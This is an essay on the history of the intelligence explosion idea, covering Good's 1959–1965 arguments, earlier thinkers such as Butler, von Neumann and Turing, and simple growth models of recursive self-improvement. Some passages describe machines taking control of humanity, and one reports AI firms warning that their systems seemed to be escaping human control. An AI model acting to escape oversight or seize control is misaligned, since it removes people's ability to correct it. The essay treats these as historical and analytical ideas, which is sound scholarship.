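# From I. J. Good's intelligence explosion to transhumanist hopes for a post-human future: the history of an idea

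## The terms, and the arithmetic of self-improvement

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good claimed that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual task would also outdo them at designing machines, and that the machines it designed would soon far surpass human intelligence. He called this an intelligence explosion. Computer scientists, novelists and philosophers have since taken up the idea, often along with the hope that technology will take people beyond the limits of human biology. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, wrote that such an event might bring a cure for all known diseases and an end to poverty, or might end the human race. More recently, the Harvard Gazette, in *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*, reported that people at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI firms had spent a month warning the public that their systems seemed to be escaping human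 control.

The vocabulary has changed over sixty years. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity, including machine design. Most later authors use the term superintelligence, meaning an intellect far above the best human minds in nearly every field. Chalmers suggested, as a yardstick, a gap at least as wide as the one between the cleverest human and a mouse. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system produces a better AI system, which produces a better one in turn. In the strict sense, no human researcher takes part. An intelligence explosion is a rapid, large rise in machine intelligence caused by recursive self-improvement. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and it is called fast or slow depending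 on how long it takes.

### Four ideas that travel together

The word "singularity" causes most of the confusion. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, the Oxford researcher Sandberg (2009) counted nine meanings and found that writers often conflate them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who did much to popularise the phrase "recursive self-improvement", had already sorted the discussion into three schools in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, MIRI (2007). He objected to mashing them into "Singularity paste". His three schools and the hope for a post-human future amount to four separate claims, and a reasonable person can accept any one of them and reject the rest.

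Accelerating technological change is the most familiar of these ideas. Technology helps people to make more technology, so each century sees more change than the one before. In its strong form, the claim is also that progress follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so a careful observer can predict when a given invention will arrive. Human engineers with ever better tools would be enough for all of this, without any machine cleverer than a person.

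The novelist Vernor Vinge used "singularity" to mean a limit to prediction, the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future unpredictable to us. Yudkowsky illustrated the reasoning with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move would have to play chess at its level. A single superhuman mind would create this limit even if it never built a successor. The limit could also arrive without accelerating progress. Sandberg sketched a case in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises at a steady rate. Observers are poor at distinguishing levels of intelligence far below their own, so they would notice very little for decades, until the machines crossed the narrow human range in what looked like a leap.

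In an intelligence explosion, the machines' own design work drives the rise in intelligence. It could begin whether technology in general was accelerating, steady or stagnant. The strong versions of the three claims conflict, as Yudkowsky pointed out. Someone who extends today's trend in computing power to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, is assuming that people can forecast a world such minds will shape, and that those minds will do nothing to speed up the trend.

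The fourth idea, transhumanism, is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and fixed intelligence. A posthuman is a being whose capacities exceed those of present humans so far that it no longer counts as human. Chalmers listed several ways to enhance a brain without first building an AI: genetics, drugs, surgery, implants and even education. Mind uploading, the proposed transfer of a person's mind to a computer by copying the brain's working structure, is a more radical route. Medicine and engineering might produce posthumans over centuries without an intelligence explosion, and an explosion might leave human bodies and minds unchanged, or destroy them. Transhumanism also includes a value judgement that the other three ideas lack, and many people expect an intelligence explosion but dread it.

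*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as the mechanism, the intelligence explosion as the process and the singularity as the end state. This fairly summarizes what believers expect, but recursive self-improvement can happen without an explosion, and simple arithmetic shows when.

### One equation, three kinds of growth

Let A stand for the capability of the AI systems that do AI research. The simplest model of a feedback loop is

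dA/dt = c·A^p

The left side is how fast capability grows. The constant c covers everything outside the loop, such as the number of computers. The exponent p measures how strongly capability feeds back into progress. If A doubles, progress becomes 2^p times as fast.

When p is below 1, doubling the researchers' capability less than doubles the speed of their research. Capability still grows, but each doubling takes longer than the last. At p = ½ it grows with the square of time, and at p = 0, where better AI makes no difference to the pace, it grows in a straight line. When p equals 1, doubling capability doubles the speed of research, so growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. When p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the shrinking times add up to a finite total, so the curve reaches infinity at a definite date.

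Whether progress accelerates therefore depends on the returns to research, meaning how much further progress a given increase in research effort produces. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply the same threshold to the efficiency of AI algorithms and split the exponent into two parts. The first is the effect of past discoveries on new ones, which in most industries is well below 1 because the easy ideas are found first. The second is the effect of better algorithms on the AI's capability, multiplied by the effect of greater capability on the speed of the search for better algorithms. If the first part were 0.4, the second would have to exceed 0.6 for progress to accelerate without more people or computers. Either part could change over time, so an acceleration might well die out.

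The research organisation Forethought remarks in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that perhaps nobody in the field believes capability will become infinite. The claim is that the curve fits for a while, possibly across an enormous range of capability, before some limit slows the growth. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for the literal mathematical case, whereas Chalmers and most others use it for the steep climb, wherever it stops.

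The value of p also depends on how intelligence is measured, which is a more awkward problem. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the standard rating for players. But Elo is logarithmic, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. The same history therefore gives p = 0 on the Elo scale and p = 1 on the odds scale, and neither is obviously the right scale for intelligence. Growth to infinity in a finite time, however, would show up on both.

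### Twelve months, then six, then three

Suppose that an AI system redesigns itself, that the first redesign takes 12 months, and that each later one takes half as long as the one before. The times are 12 months, 6, 3, 1½ and so on. However many of them one adds up, the total never passes 24 months:

12 + 6 + 3 + 1½ + … = 12 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 12 × 2 = 24

Infinitely many redesigns fit into two years. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff made an argument of this kind in 1985. If each redesign also doubles capability, capability grows exactly as in the equation above with p = 2.

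The table varies only the timing. It gives the month in which each redesign would be complete under four assumptions. The first redesign takes 12 months in every case.

| Redesign | Each takes twice as long as the last | All take 12 months | Times of 12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 … (12 divided by the redesign's number) | Each takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 36 | 24 | 18 | 18 |
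| 3rd | 84 | 36 | 22 | 21 |
| 4th | 180 | 48 | 25 | 22.5 |
| 5th | 372 | 60 | 27.4 | 23.25 |
| 10th | 12,276 | 120 | 35.1 | 23.98 |

With lengthening intervals, the tenth redesign arrives after 1,023 years, even though every machine improves on its maker. If each step doubles capability, that column is the case p = 0, and the column of equal intervals is p = 1, which is exponential growth. In the fourth column the intervals shrink without end, yet their sum eventually passes any limit, so only finitely many redesigns fit into any finite stretch of time. Such growth outruns every exponential but never reaches infinity in a finite time. For that to happen, the intervals must shrink fast enough that their sum stays finite.

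Forethought rightly stresses this point, because real redesigns take time. Rewriting the software tools around a model may take seconds, a better main training run takes months, and replacing the machines that print computer chips takes decades. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* therefore separates an explosion in software alone from one that would need new chip technology or new factories. If some part of the work can never take less than a month, the time per step stops halving there. Capability can still double every month, but it cannot reach infinity by any date, however large the gain per step. This limit does not make the process safe. Forethought adds that even a tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would fit a decade of progress into each year.

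The size of the steps matters just as much. Chalmers regarded one assumption as the most crucial in the whole argument for an explosion, and named it the proportionality thesis: a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. He then described how it might fail. A 10% gain in one generation might yield 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. Compounded, the improvement over the starting point runs as follows:

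- after one redesign, 10%
- after two, 15.5%
- after three, 18.4%
- after five, 20.6%
- after infinitely many, about 21.4%

If the first redesign brings a 10% gain and each later gain is half the one before, every machine builds a better successor, but the series never gets more than about 21% better than its first member. This limit holds even if the intervals between redesigns also halve, starting at 12 months, so that infinitely many generations pass within 24 months. If the gains stayed at 10% while the intervals halved, capability would pass every bound within those two years. With 10% gains and one redesign a year, capability would double in a little over seven years, which is fast but hardly an explosion.

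There is a borderline case here too, in which the nth redesign raises capability by 10% divided by n (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on). The gains shrink steadily, but capability still grows without limit. Doubling the starting capability would take about 600 redesigns.

Recursion alone does not imply an explosion. Whether one occurs depends on the size of each step and the time it takes, and either may be hard for an outside observer to judge. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder, and calls progress self-amplifying only when the feedback is greater. In his model, a large budget can produce fast progress without self-amplification, and progress may look ordinary for some time after self-amplification begins.

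### Helping researchers and replacing them

The examples above assume a machine that works alone, as did Good's argument and Yudkowsky's idea of a seed AI, an initial system built to understand and improve its own design. But according to *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), AI already automates significant parts of AI research, while no system that a company has disclosed sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

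Both situations are called recursive self-improvement, which causes a fair amount of the confusion in current debate. Anthropic, as quoted in the Harvard Gazette, uses the term for a system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Forethought uses it even where people still do almost all the work. The newsletter post *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, proposes the terms weak and strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is an important input to more and better versions of itself, as when Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron. In strong recursion, the technology plans and carries out the development of its successor on its own, and the author knows of no case in history. AI research automation is a convenient term for the broad category, the use of AI systems to develop AI, with or without human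 direction.

Suppose a redesign takes 12 months, including three months of work that only people can do, such as judging which experiments deserve the computers. Even infinitely fast AI could only cut the cycle to three months. AI that assists researchers can therefore quadruple the pace, but the intervals cannot keep halving. A machine that replaced the researchers would remove that limit, but others would remain, such as the length of a training run, and the replacement would not by itself stop ideas from getting harder to find. For that reason, Cunningham and colleagues reject Good's inference that an explosion must "unquestionably" follow from a machine that can design better machines.

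Self-amplification is also possible with people involved. Burtsev counts human researchers as part of the loop. He says a laboratory that checks and adopts AI-made improvements efficiently may pass on more of the gain than a fully autonomous system whose results keep failing their tests. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish being able to automate research from actually doing so. AI might match human researchers at the same cost while regulation or slow adoption kept people doing the research.

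## Ideas before Good, 1863 to 1958

Most parts of Good's argument were in print before he put them together. Earlier writers had asked what either machines or people might become, and the English author Samuel Butler asked about both.

### Machines as the next species

In June 1863 Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer in New Zealand, wrote to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, under the name Cellarius. He had read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after he emigrated, and in his letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, he applied Darwin's theory to machines. He compared a simple lever with the machinery of the *Great Eastern*, the giant steamship of the day, and argued that machines had developed enormously while animals and plants had hardly changed. He thought human convenience shaped machines as natural selection shaped living things. Engineers were also giving them more and more "self-regulating,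 self-acting power", which Butler expected to become for machines what intellect is for people.

Butler concluded that machines would one day rule, and that people would be to them what horses and dogs are to people. At first the machines would treat their human servants kindly, because they could not reproduce or repair themselves without help. People would lose that protection if machines ever developed reproductive organs of their own. Butler thought this might well happen, since machines already helped to make machines and people stood to gain from taking the process further. He called for immediate war to the death against every machine. If this was impossible, he argued, then the enslavement of humanity had already begun.

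It is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant this. Taylor and Dorin (2020) note in *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter of their history of self-reproducing machines, that scholars still disagree over whether he wanted to support Darwin or criticise him. In *Lucubratio Ebria* (1865) he took nearly the opposite view of machines, describing them as extra limbs that people had added to their bodies, to their great benefit. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872) he returned to his earlier worries. He saw no limit to what improvements might do as they accumulated over generations of machines, and he feared that human bodies would waste away from disuse.

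In all these versions, people breed the machines. A better steam engine does not design its successor, so progress does not speed up as the machines become more capable. Butler extrapolated a past trend but gave no mechanism by which machines would drive it themselves.

Writers for American science fiction magazines imagined machines that evolved without a human breeder. Taylor and Dorin, in *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, regard S. Fowler Wright's story *Automata* (1929) as perhaps the first of its kind. In it, machines design their own offspring and humanity dies out. Campbell (1932), in *The Last Evolution*, came closer to Good's loop. Aliens attack the solar system in the twenty-sixth century, and Earth's intelligent machines pool six centuries of science in a new machine called F-1. F-1 soon builds F-2, which runs on a more powerful source of energy, but wrecks its own generators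 doing so. F-2 says that F-1 is not worth repairing because F-2's type is better. F-2 then builds a sphere of pure force, but has to destroy it when it attacks. A second sphere grows by itself and drives the invaders off, too late to save humanity.

Campbell's story thus has several generations of machines, each designing a better one, in a matter of days. But F-2's design relies on a hunch about hydrogen from a human scientist, Roal, and F-2 admits that human intuition also prompted the sphere. The chain then stops. F-2 tells the story some 125,000 years later, when beings of force fill the solar system, and mentions no further successors. Campbell gave no argument that a better designer must in turn produce an even better one. In his later story *The Machine* (1935), as Taylor and Dorin summarise it, the inhabitants of another planet order a thinking machine to make better versions of itself.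 The resulting machine looks after them so well that they degenerate, and it leaves so that they can learn to live without it.

### Von Neumann's threshold

Campbell assumed that a machine can build something more complicated than itself. The Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann thought this needed proof. He addressed the problem at a symposium in 1948 and at greater length in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949. After von Neumann's death, Arthur Burks edited the lectures as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966).

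Von Neumann began with two beliefs that seem obvious but contradict each other. Living things have descended from far simpler ancestors, so something simple can evidently give rise to something more complicated. But a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and an automaton that builds another must, it seems, contain both a full description of the product and instructions for assembling it. If so, each generation of machines should be simpler than the one before. By "complication" he meant how involved a thing's purposeful operations are. He admitted he had no proper measure of it, and used the number of elementary parts as a crude substitute.

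To settle the matter, he imagined an automaton floating among an unlimited supply of about a dozen kinds of simple parts, including switches, rigid girders, a "muscle" that contracts, and tools that join or cut. A chain of girders with side pieces attached could carry a coded description of any automaton X, written φ(X).

1. Automaton A is a general builder. It reads φ(X), using up the chain as it goes, and assembles X. The product is no more complicated than what went in, because φ(X) is as complicated as X.
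2. Automaton B is a copier. It turns one φ(X) into two. Copying a chain is easy, whereas copying a finished machine, with parts connected in every direction, is hard.
3. Automaton C is a controller. It makes B produce two copies of φ(X), makes A build X from one of them, attaches the other to X, and releases the pair.
4. Now let X be the whole assembly, A + B + C. Given its own description, the assembly builds another A + B + C and attaches the description to it. The machine has reproduced itself.
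5. Finally, add any further automaton D to the description. The assembly A + B + C, supplied with φ(A + B + C + D), builds A + B + C + D and hands on the description. The offspring contains a component that its parent lacked.

Von Neumann avoided circularity in the fourth step by defining A, B and C to work for any X before he put the assembly itself in X's place. One objection to the fifth step is that somebody had to write D into the description, so the extra complexity came from outside. Von Neumann answered by pointing to mutation. A random change to A, B or C themselves usually stops the machine from reproducing properly. If the change is in the description instead, the machine produces an altered offspring, and if the altered part is D, that offspring can still reproduce and will pass the change on.

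He concluded that automata below a minimum size, which he guessed at millions of parts, can build only simpler automata. Larger ones can build automata as complicated as themselves or more so, and the process, "if properly arranged, can become explosive". In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline posted on the web forum Less Wrong, lukeprog (2012) judged this very close to the idea of an intelligence explosion.

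Von Neumann's wording resembles Good's, but his argument is quite different. He measured complexity by counting parts and said nothing about intelligence. His machines improve by chance and inheritance, as animals do, and a more complicated machine is no better at designing the next one. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* describes his threshold as the minimum complexity at which evolution by natural selection can begin. His purpose was partly practical, however. Taylor and Dorin say in *From Idea to Reality* that he saw reproduction and evolution as a way to obtain machines that could solve hard problems in science and engineering.

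Von Neumann's threshold is a different condition from the one on returns to research. A family of machines could be far above his minimum and still level off if the gains shrank quickly enough from one generation to the next. He proved that complexity can grow in principle, but did not establish how fast. His first design also ignored fuel and energy. He later worked out a version on a grid of squares, but the machine and its description needed about 200,000 squares, and nobody ran even a simplified version on a computer until the 1990s.

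### Turing's broadcast and Ulam's recollection

Alan Turing, the British mathematician whose theory of universal computing machines had inspired von Neumann's design, was more direct about who would end up in charge. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC discussion programme made in Manchester, Turing (1951) disputed the common claim that a machine cannot think for you. He proposed educating a machine much as one would a child. It would keep a record of its experiences and consult it before each choice. Its teacher would have a pleasure key, which would tend to fix the machine's current habits, and a pain key, which would tend to break them up.

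Turing thought that once such a method had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He therefore concluded that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

Turing's machines get ahead by learning and by living longer than their teachers. The year before, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, he had also suggested that a machine could watch the results of its own behaviour and modify its programs to serve some purpose better. That is a form of self-improvement, but he did not argue that such a machine would be better at making the next improvement, and he gave no reason to expect the process to accelerate. His "not long" was an intuition about how fast machines would learn.

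The word "singularity" entered the discussion through a tribute to von Neumann, published in 1958, the year after his death, by his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which appeared to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Vinge (1993) quoted the passage in *Technological Singularity* and remarked that von Neumann appeared to be thinking of normal progress, without any superhuman intellect.

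Vinge was probably right. Ulam's sentence mentions technology and changes in the way people live, but not the automata of the Illinois lectures, even though von Neumann had proposed an "explosive" process there. The sentence is also Ulam's paraphrase, published after von Neumann, the only other person known to have been in the conversation, had died. It is good evidence that two leading mathematicians of the 1950s talked about accelerating change, but we can't reliably infer from it where von Neumann thought that change would lead.

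### Improving people

The second line of thought, led by biologists, concerned the human body. In *Daedalus*, a paper he read to a Cambridge society in 1923, the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane predicted ectogenesis, the growth of babies outside the womb. Part of the paper is an imagined essay by a future student, who reports that the first such child was born in 1951 and that women now bear fewer than a third of England's children. In the essay, a small, superior minority of men and women supply the eggs and sperm, and each generation improves on the last.

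This was a eugenic proposal, a plan to improve the human stock by controlling who has descendants. Haldane's student says that civilisation would have collapsed without ectogenesis, because the less desirable part of the population was having more children. But Haldane was critical of the eugenics movement. He mocked its officials in *Daedalus*, and in *Heredity and Politics* (1938) he attacked the case for compulsory sterilisation.

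The crystallographer J. D. Bernal went much further in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), and relied more on engineering than on breeding. Taylor and Dorin describe his plan for hollow globes in space, about ten miles across, each housing twenty or thirty thousand people. The globes would grow, build new globes, compete for sunlight and asteroids, and eventually leave the solar system. The inhabitants would replace their organs with artificial ones until little of the original body was left. Bernal wrote that "normal man is an evolutionary dead end", and thought mechanical man continued evolution more faithfully than people who stayed as they were.

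Bernal described self-reproducing structures two decades before von Neumann, but his had people living inside and controlling them. He also expected scientists to create artificial life and to prevent it from evolving freely except in experiments. He thought the greatest obstacle was psychological, since people already felt a distaste for mechanisation. He thought humanity might split in two, with one branch living close to nature and the other remaking itself.

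Julian Huxley, a biologist and the first director-general of UNESCO, supplied the name in his essay *Transhumanism* (1957). He wrote that the human species as a whole could transcend itself, while remaining human, by realising new possibilities of its nature. He proposed mostly social means: studying human potential systematically, removing the poverty and disease that stunted it, and limiting population growth for the sake of quality. He did not discuss thinking machines. The word therefore had a milder meaning at first than it later acquired, and Bernal's mechanical man is closer to a posthuman than anything in Huxley's essay.

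Huxley's commitment to eugenics was open and lasting. In a 1946 pamphlet on UNESCO's purpose, he conceded that a radical eugenic policy was politically impossible for the time being, but wanted the subject examined so that the unthinkable might become thinkable. He became president of Britain's Eugenics Society in 1959, two years after his essay on transhumanism appeared. Critics of today's AI companies emphasize this link between transhumanism and eugenics.

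### Influence and resemblance

Similar ideas recur often in these texts, which may suggest a line of descent from Butler to Good. Some links are well documented. The novelist E. M. Forster acknowledged Butler's influence on his work, which includes *The Machine Stops* (1909), a story about people who waste away in the care of a global machine. Turing referred his listeners to *Erewhon* when he told them to expect the machines to take control.

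Butler's suspicion of George Eliot shows the risk of assuming influence. In 1879 Eliot published a short dialogue about machines that repair and reproduce themselves and drive humanity to extinction, and Butler believed she had "cribbed" it from *Erewhon*. Taylor and Dorin are not convinced. Eliot had read Darwin within days of publication, knew him personally, and lived with a writer who was studying whether animals are machines, so she could have arrived at the idea without Butler.

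In a paper for a Cambridge discussion club in about 1867, the economist Alfred Marshall described a machine that learns by tightening the bands between its wheels and that might make varied copies of itself for natural selection to work on. Historians did not publish the paper until 1994, so authors who came after him can hardly have taken the idea from it. *An Afterword to Rise of the Self-Replicators* adds several more early authors who came to light only after Taylor and Dorin's book appeared. Darwin's theory and the sight of machines making machines seem to have been enough to give several people the idea independently.

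The dates also count against von Neumann's remark about an "explosive" process as a source for Good, because it appeared in the 1966 book and Good had written of an explosion in machine design by 1959. He could have read the 1948 paper, which was in print by 1951 and included the threshold but not the word "explosive". Turing is a more plausible source, because Good worked with him on German codes during the war, but this shows only that they had the opportunity to talk. Good himself hinted at science fiction when he remarked in 1965 that people seldom made his point outside it, but he did not say which stories he had in mind.

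The best-documented readers of Bernal were interested in space. The novelist Olaf Stapledon wrote about artificial planets like Bernal's in *Star Maker* (1937), the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke called Bernal's book the most brilliant attempt at scientific prediction ever made, and a 1975 NASA study named a space colony design after him. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed Haldane, Bernal and Huxley as forerunners in a 2005 history of transhumanist thought. Organised transhumanism was well over a decade old by then, so the movement may have found these forerunners after it had formed its views.

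## I. J. Good's argument and his later doubts

Good developed his argument over about fourteen years. When he announced the intelligence explosion in 1965, he cited three of his own earlier texts. The oldest was a review of a book on calculating machines by D. R. Hartree, a British pioneer of computing (Good 1951, in *Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books*). Hartree had an open mind about whether machines would one day "think for themselves". Good answered that if future machines could do so, machines designed before 1948 presumably could too, given a suitable program and a store of random numbers. He guessed that a machine would go from being a person's intellectual inferior to his superior when it could do its own programming, and that it might then become "a modern oracle".

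Good goes no further in the review and doesn't mention a second machine or any acceleration. But he had already identified work on computers themselves as the skill that would matter most.

### The perceptron lecture

In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his book *Our Final Invention*, the film-maker James Barrat reports that Good and Turing discussed intelligent machines during the war at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. Good was also one of the main users there of Colossus, an early electronic computer. Barrat suspects that Good found it easy to imagine a machine saving humanity because he had seen machines help to win a war. But Good himself, in a 1996 interview that Barrat cites, said his work on artificial neural networks had prompted the 1965 paper.

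That work began with the perceptron, a machine devised by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, which learned to sort visual patterns by strengthening connections between artificial neurons. Good lectured on it at an IBM laboratory in December 1958, and IBM printed the lecture the following June. (Barrat dates the IBM work to 1960, but the printed report carries the earlier dates.) In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) first credited Rosenblatt with choosing a good name and getting a lot of publicity for it. He was not much impressed by the results, because Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems and, as far as Good knew, nobody had properly reported the experiments.

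Good still liked the general approach. A large network with random connections might already contain every circuit it would ever need, so engineers might copy the brain's structure without first understanding intelligence. He also defined learning in a way that comes close to self-improvement. An organisation with an aim learns if it uses experience to improve its procedure for reaching that aim. Its method of changing that procedure is itself a "type II" procedure, which experience may also improve, and so on.

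The explosion appears on the last page of the lecture, and Good did not connect it with this ladder of procedures. He argued that once engineers had a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they could set it to design a better one, and an explosion would "clearly" occur. People would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and would no longer need to work. Even in this first printed version of the argument, Good said that the outcome might be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. He thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

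He also thought that a mechanical brain would probably not be of much use until it was near a "critical size", in which case the world would pass very quickly from having no good machines to having a great many excellent ones. He therefore especially valued research on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. He guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989.

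### From the lizard to Newton

In 1962 Good helped to edit *The Scientist Speculates*, an anthology of what he called partly baked ideas, and contributed the essay *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. The essay explained how engineers might build the first good machine. A human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, and Good attributed only about a million of those years to the human form. He inferred that most of the difficulty lay far back in that history, and that the main task was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard.

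After that, progress would depend mostly on money. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times as much as the lizard, but a small percentage more would pay for one with the latent intelligence of the baby Newton, or better. People would then educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. The result would "unquestionably" be an explosive development in science, with giant strides every month in fields such as medicine. A note defines "explosive" as far faster than any earlier development in any science. This definition is modest because a single large jump in the pace of discovery would satisfy it, even if the pace then stayed constant.

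Good thought the machines would have to give advice on economics and government, if only to deal with problems they had caused, such as overpopulation after the end of disease and unemployment after the arrival of efficient robots. He thought that sooner or later there should be only one such machine, under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one, he expected the two machines to meet at a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and decide to merge. He called this a possible route to world government. He guessed, "for what it is worth", that it would all happen in 1978.

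Good also considered the possibility that machine intelligence had a ceiling. Machines might be very useful for retrieving information, translating languages and even writing verse, but uninspired by the standards of gifted people. The main hope of an explosion would then lie in "specially bred men and women". Haldane's imagined student had described much the same programme forty years earlier, and Good did not discuss who would do the breeding or whether anyone should. He thought the ceiling probably did not exist. If it did, he added, it might last only until the artificially bred geniuses worked on the problem.

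### The paper of 1965

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* is variously dated 1964, 1965 and 1966, though most writers use 1965. Good based it on talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963, finished a first draft in April 1963 and amended it in May 1964, which is why flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* uses that year. Virginia Tech's library catalogue records that the paper first appeared in volume 6 of *Advances in Computers*, with a copyright date of 1965. Gwern.net files a scan of the printed pages under 1966. The argument is older than any of these dates, as the IBM lecture shows.

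Good's paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." He did little to support this claim. He wrote that the machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely and might solve problems created by "microbes and men", but he did not say which dangers he had in mind or why human effort would fail against them. Barrat takes the dangers to be the nuclear arms race, war and pollution, which is a plausible reading of a paper drafted within months of the Cuban missile crisis.

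Good then had to explain why anyone would pay for such a machine. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good took this as evidence that highly intelligent people could overlook the intelligence explosion. He agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build one, they could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost.

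Good estimated, half in jest, what an ultraintelligent machine would be worth. The economist C. F. Carter had put the value of John Maynard Keynes to the world at £100,000 million or more. Good suggested that the machine would be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes", or £10¹⁷. He doubted that anyone would provide more than a "millikeynes", £100 million, to build it. On these figures, the investment would break even if the chance of success were one in a billion.

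The calculation works only if the machine is a benefit, but Good wrote in the same sentence that "the sign is uncertain". The human race might become redundant. If the machine's value is as likely to be minus a megakeynes as plus one, a small chance of success does not justify spending anything. The paper's opening sentence therefore needs an argument that the good outcome is more likely, which Good did not supply.

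He had become more cautious about timing, and now thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built within the twentieth century. He had also moved away from the idea that machines would be of little use until they reached a critical size. Until an ultraintelligent machine existed, he expected the best intellectual work to come from people and computers working closely together, and he thought their achievements by about 1980 would attract large grants for the next stage.

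### How the machine would store meaning

Good discusses the intelligence explosion in one paragraph of a paper more than fifty pages long, and most of the rest is about the brain. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a very large artificial neural network and to be very good with language, which would let its teachers instruct it quickly and later let it instruct them. He therefore wanted to know what physical form meaning takes.

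Good began with the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory that a thought corresponds to a "cell assembly", a large group of neurons that keep one another active. He modified it into the subassembly theory.

1. One assembly at a time dominates the cortex, for up to about half a second, and inhibits the others. It often represents a word or a familiar phrase, and the person is conscious of it.
2. The assembly tires and breaks up. Smaller and more tightly connected groups within it, the subassemblies, stay active for anything from a second to several minutes, typically about ten seconds. The person is not conscious of them.
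3. The surviving subassemblies, together with the current assembly and whatever the senses report, determine which assembly comes next.
4. Two ideas are associated to the extent that their assemblies share subassemblies.

Good illustrated the third step with people who can recite hundreds of digits of pi. They cannot identify the next digit from the last one alone, because each digit occurs many times. But if no run of six digits repeats within the part they have learned, the last six are always enough to identify the next. For example, the digit after 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6 is 5. Subassemblies that fade at different speeds would preserve a trace of those six digits and their order.

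The meaning of a statement, on this account, lies in the subassemblies it leaves behind, because they influence what the listener will think next. Good proposed a formula as a first approximation. For every assembly A that might come next, take

log [ P(A | the listener hears that the statement is true) / P(A | the listener hears that it is false) ]

with the listener's previous thoughts and frame of mind held fixed. The whole collection of these values represents the meaning. If news of rain makes the thought of an umbrella eight times as likely as news of dry weather does, the entry for "umbrella" is log 8. Good considered comparing the first probability with that of a listener who had heard nothing. He rejected this because someone who already believed the statement would hardly react to it, and a statement should not lose its meaning for people who agree with it.

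Good thought meaning existed for the sake of economy. If each proposition could be expressed in a hundred ways, a brain that stored wordings would need a hundred times as many entries as one that stored meanings, and 10,000 times as many links between pairs of entries. A machine would have the same reason to store meanings, but its designers would not have to solve the philosophy of language first, because a suitable network could learn from reward and punishment, much as a child does.

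Good presented all this as speculation and tested none of it. Barrat says Good was more right than he knew about neural networks, which have since become central to AI. That is little evidence about an intelligence explosion, though, because Good's theory covers only the first ultraintelligent machine. He wrote that its successors would be designed by ultraintelligent machines, "and who am I to guess what principles they will ..."

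### The argument, premise by premise

Good gave his reasoning in two sentences and left several steps to the reader. Written out in full, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine is therefore far better than any person at designing machines.
4. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine.
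5. That machine can therefore design one better than itself.
6. The better machine can design a better one still, and so on.
7. The gains stay large enough, and arrive quickly enough, to add up to an enormous rise in intelligence within a short time.
8. There will therefore be an intelligence explosion, which leaves human intelligence far behind.

The first premise is a definition, and few people would dispute the second. The fifth step has a gap. Good compared his machine with "any man however clever", but thousands of engineers would design such a machine over decades, building on one another's work. A machine that outdid each of them separately might still not outdo all of them together. Good could have answered that the owners would build many copies, and he had argued in 1962 that machines could pool their thoughts far faster than a human committee. This is a reasonable reply, but it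 makes the argument depend on the number of machines, and so on their cost.

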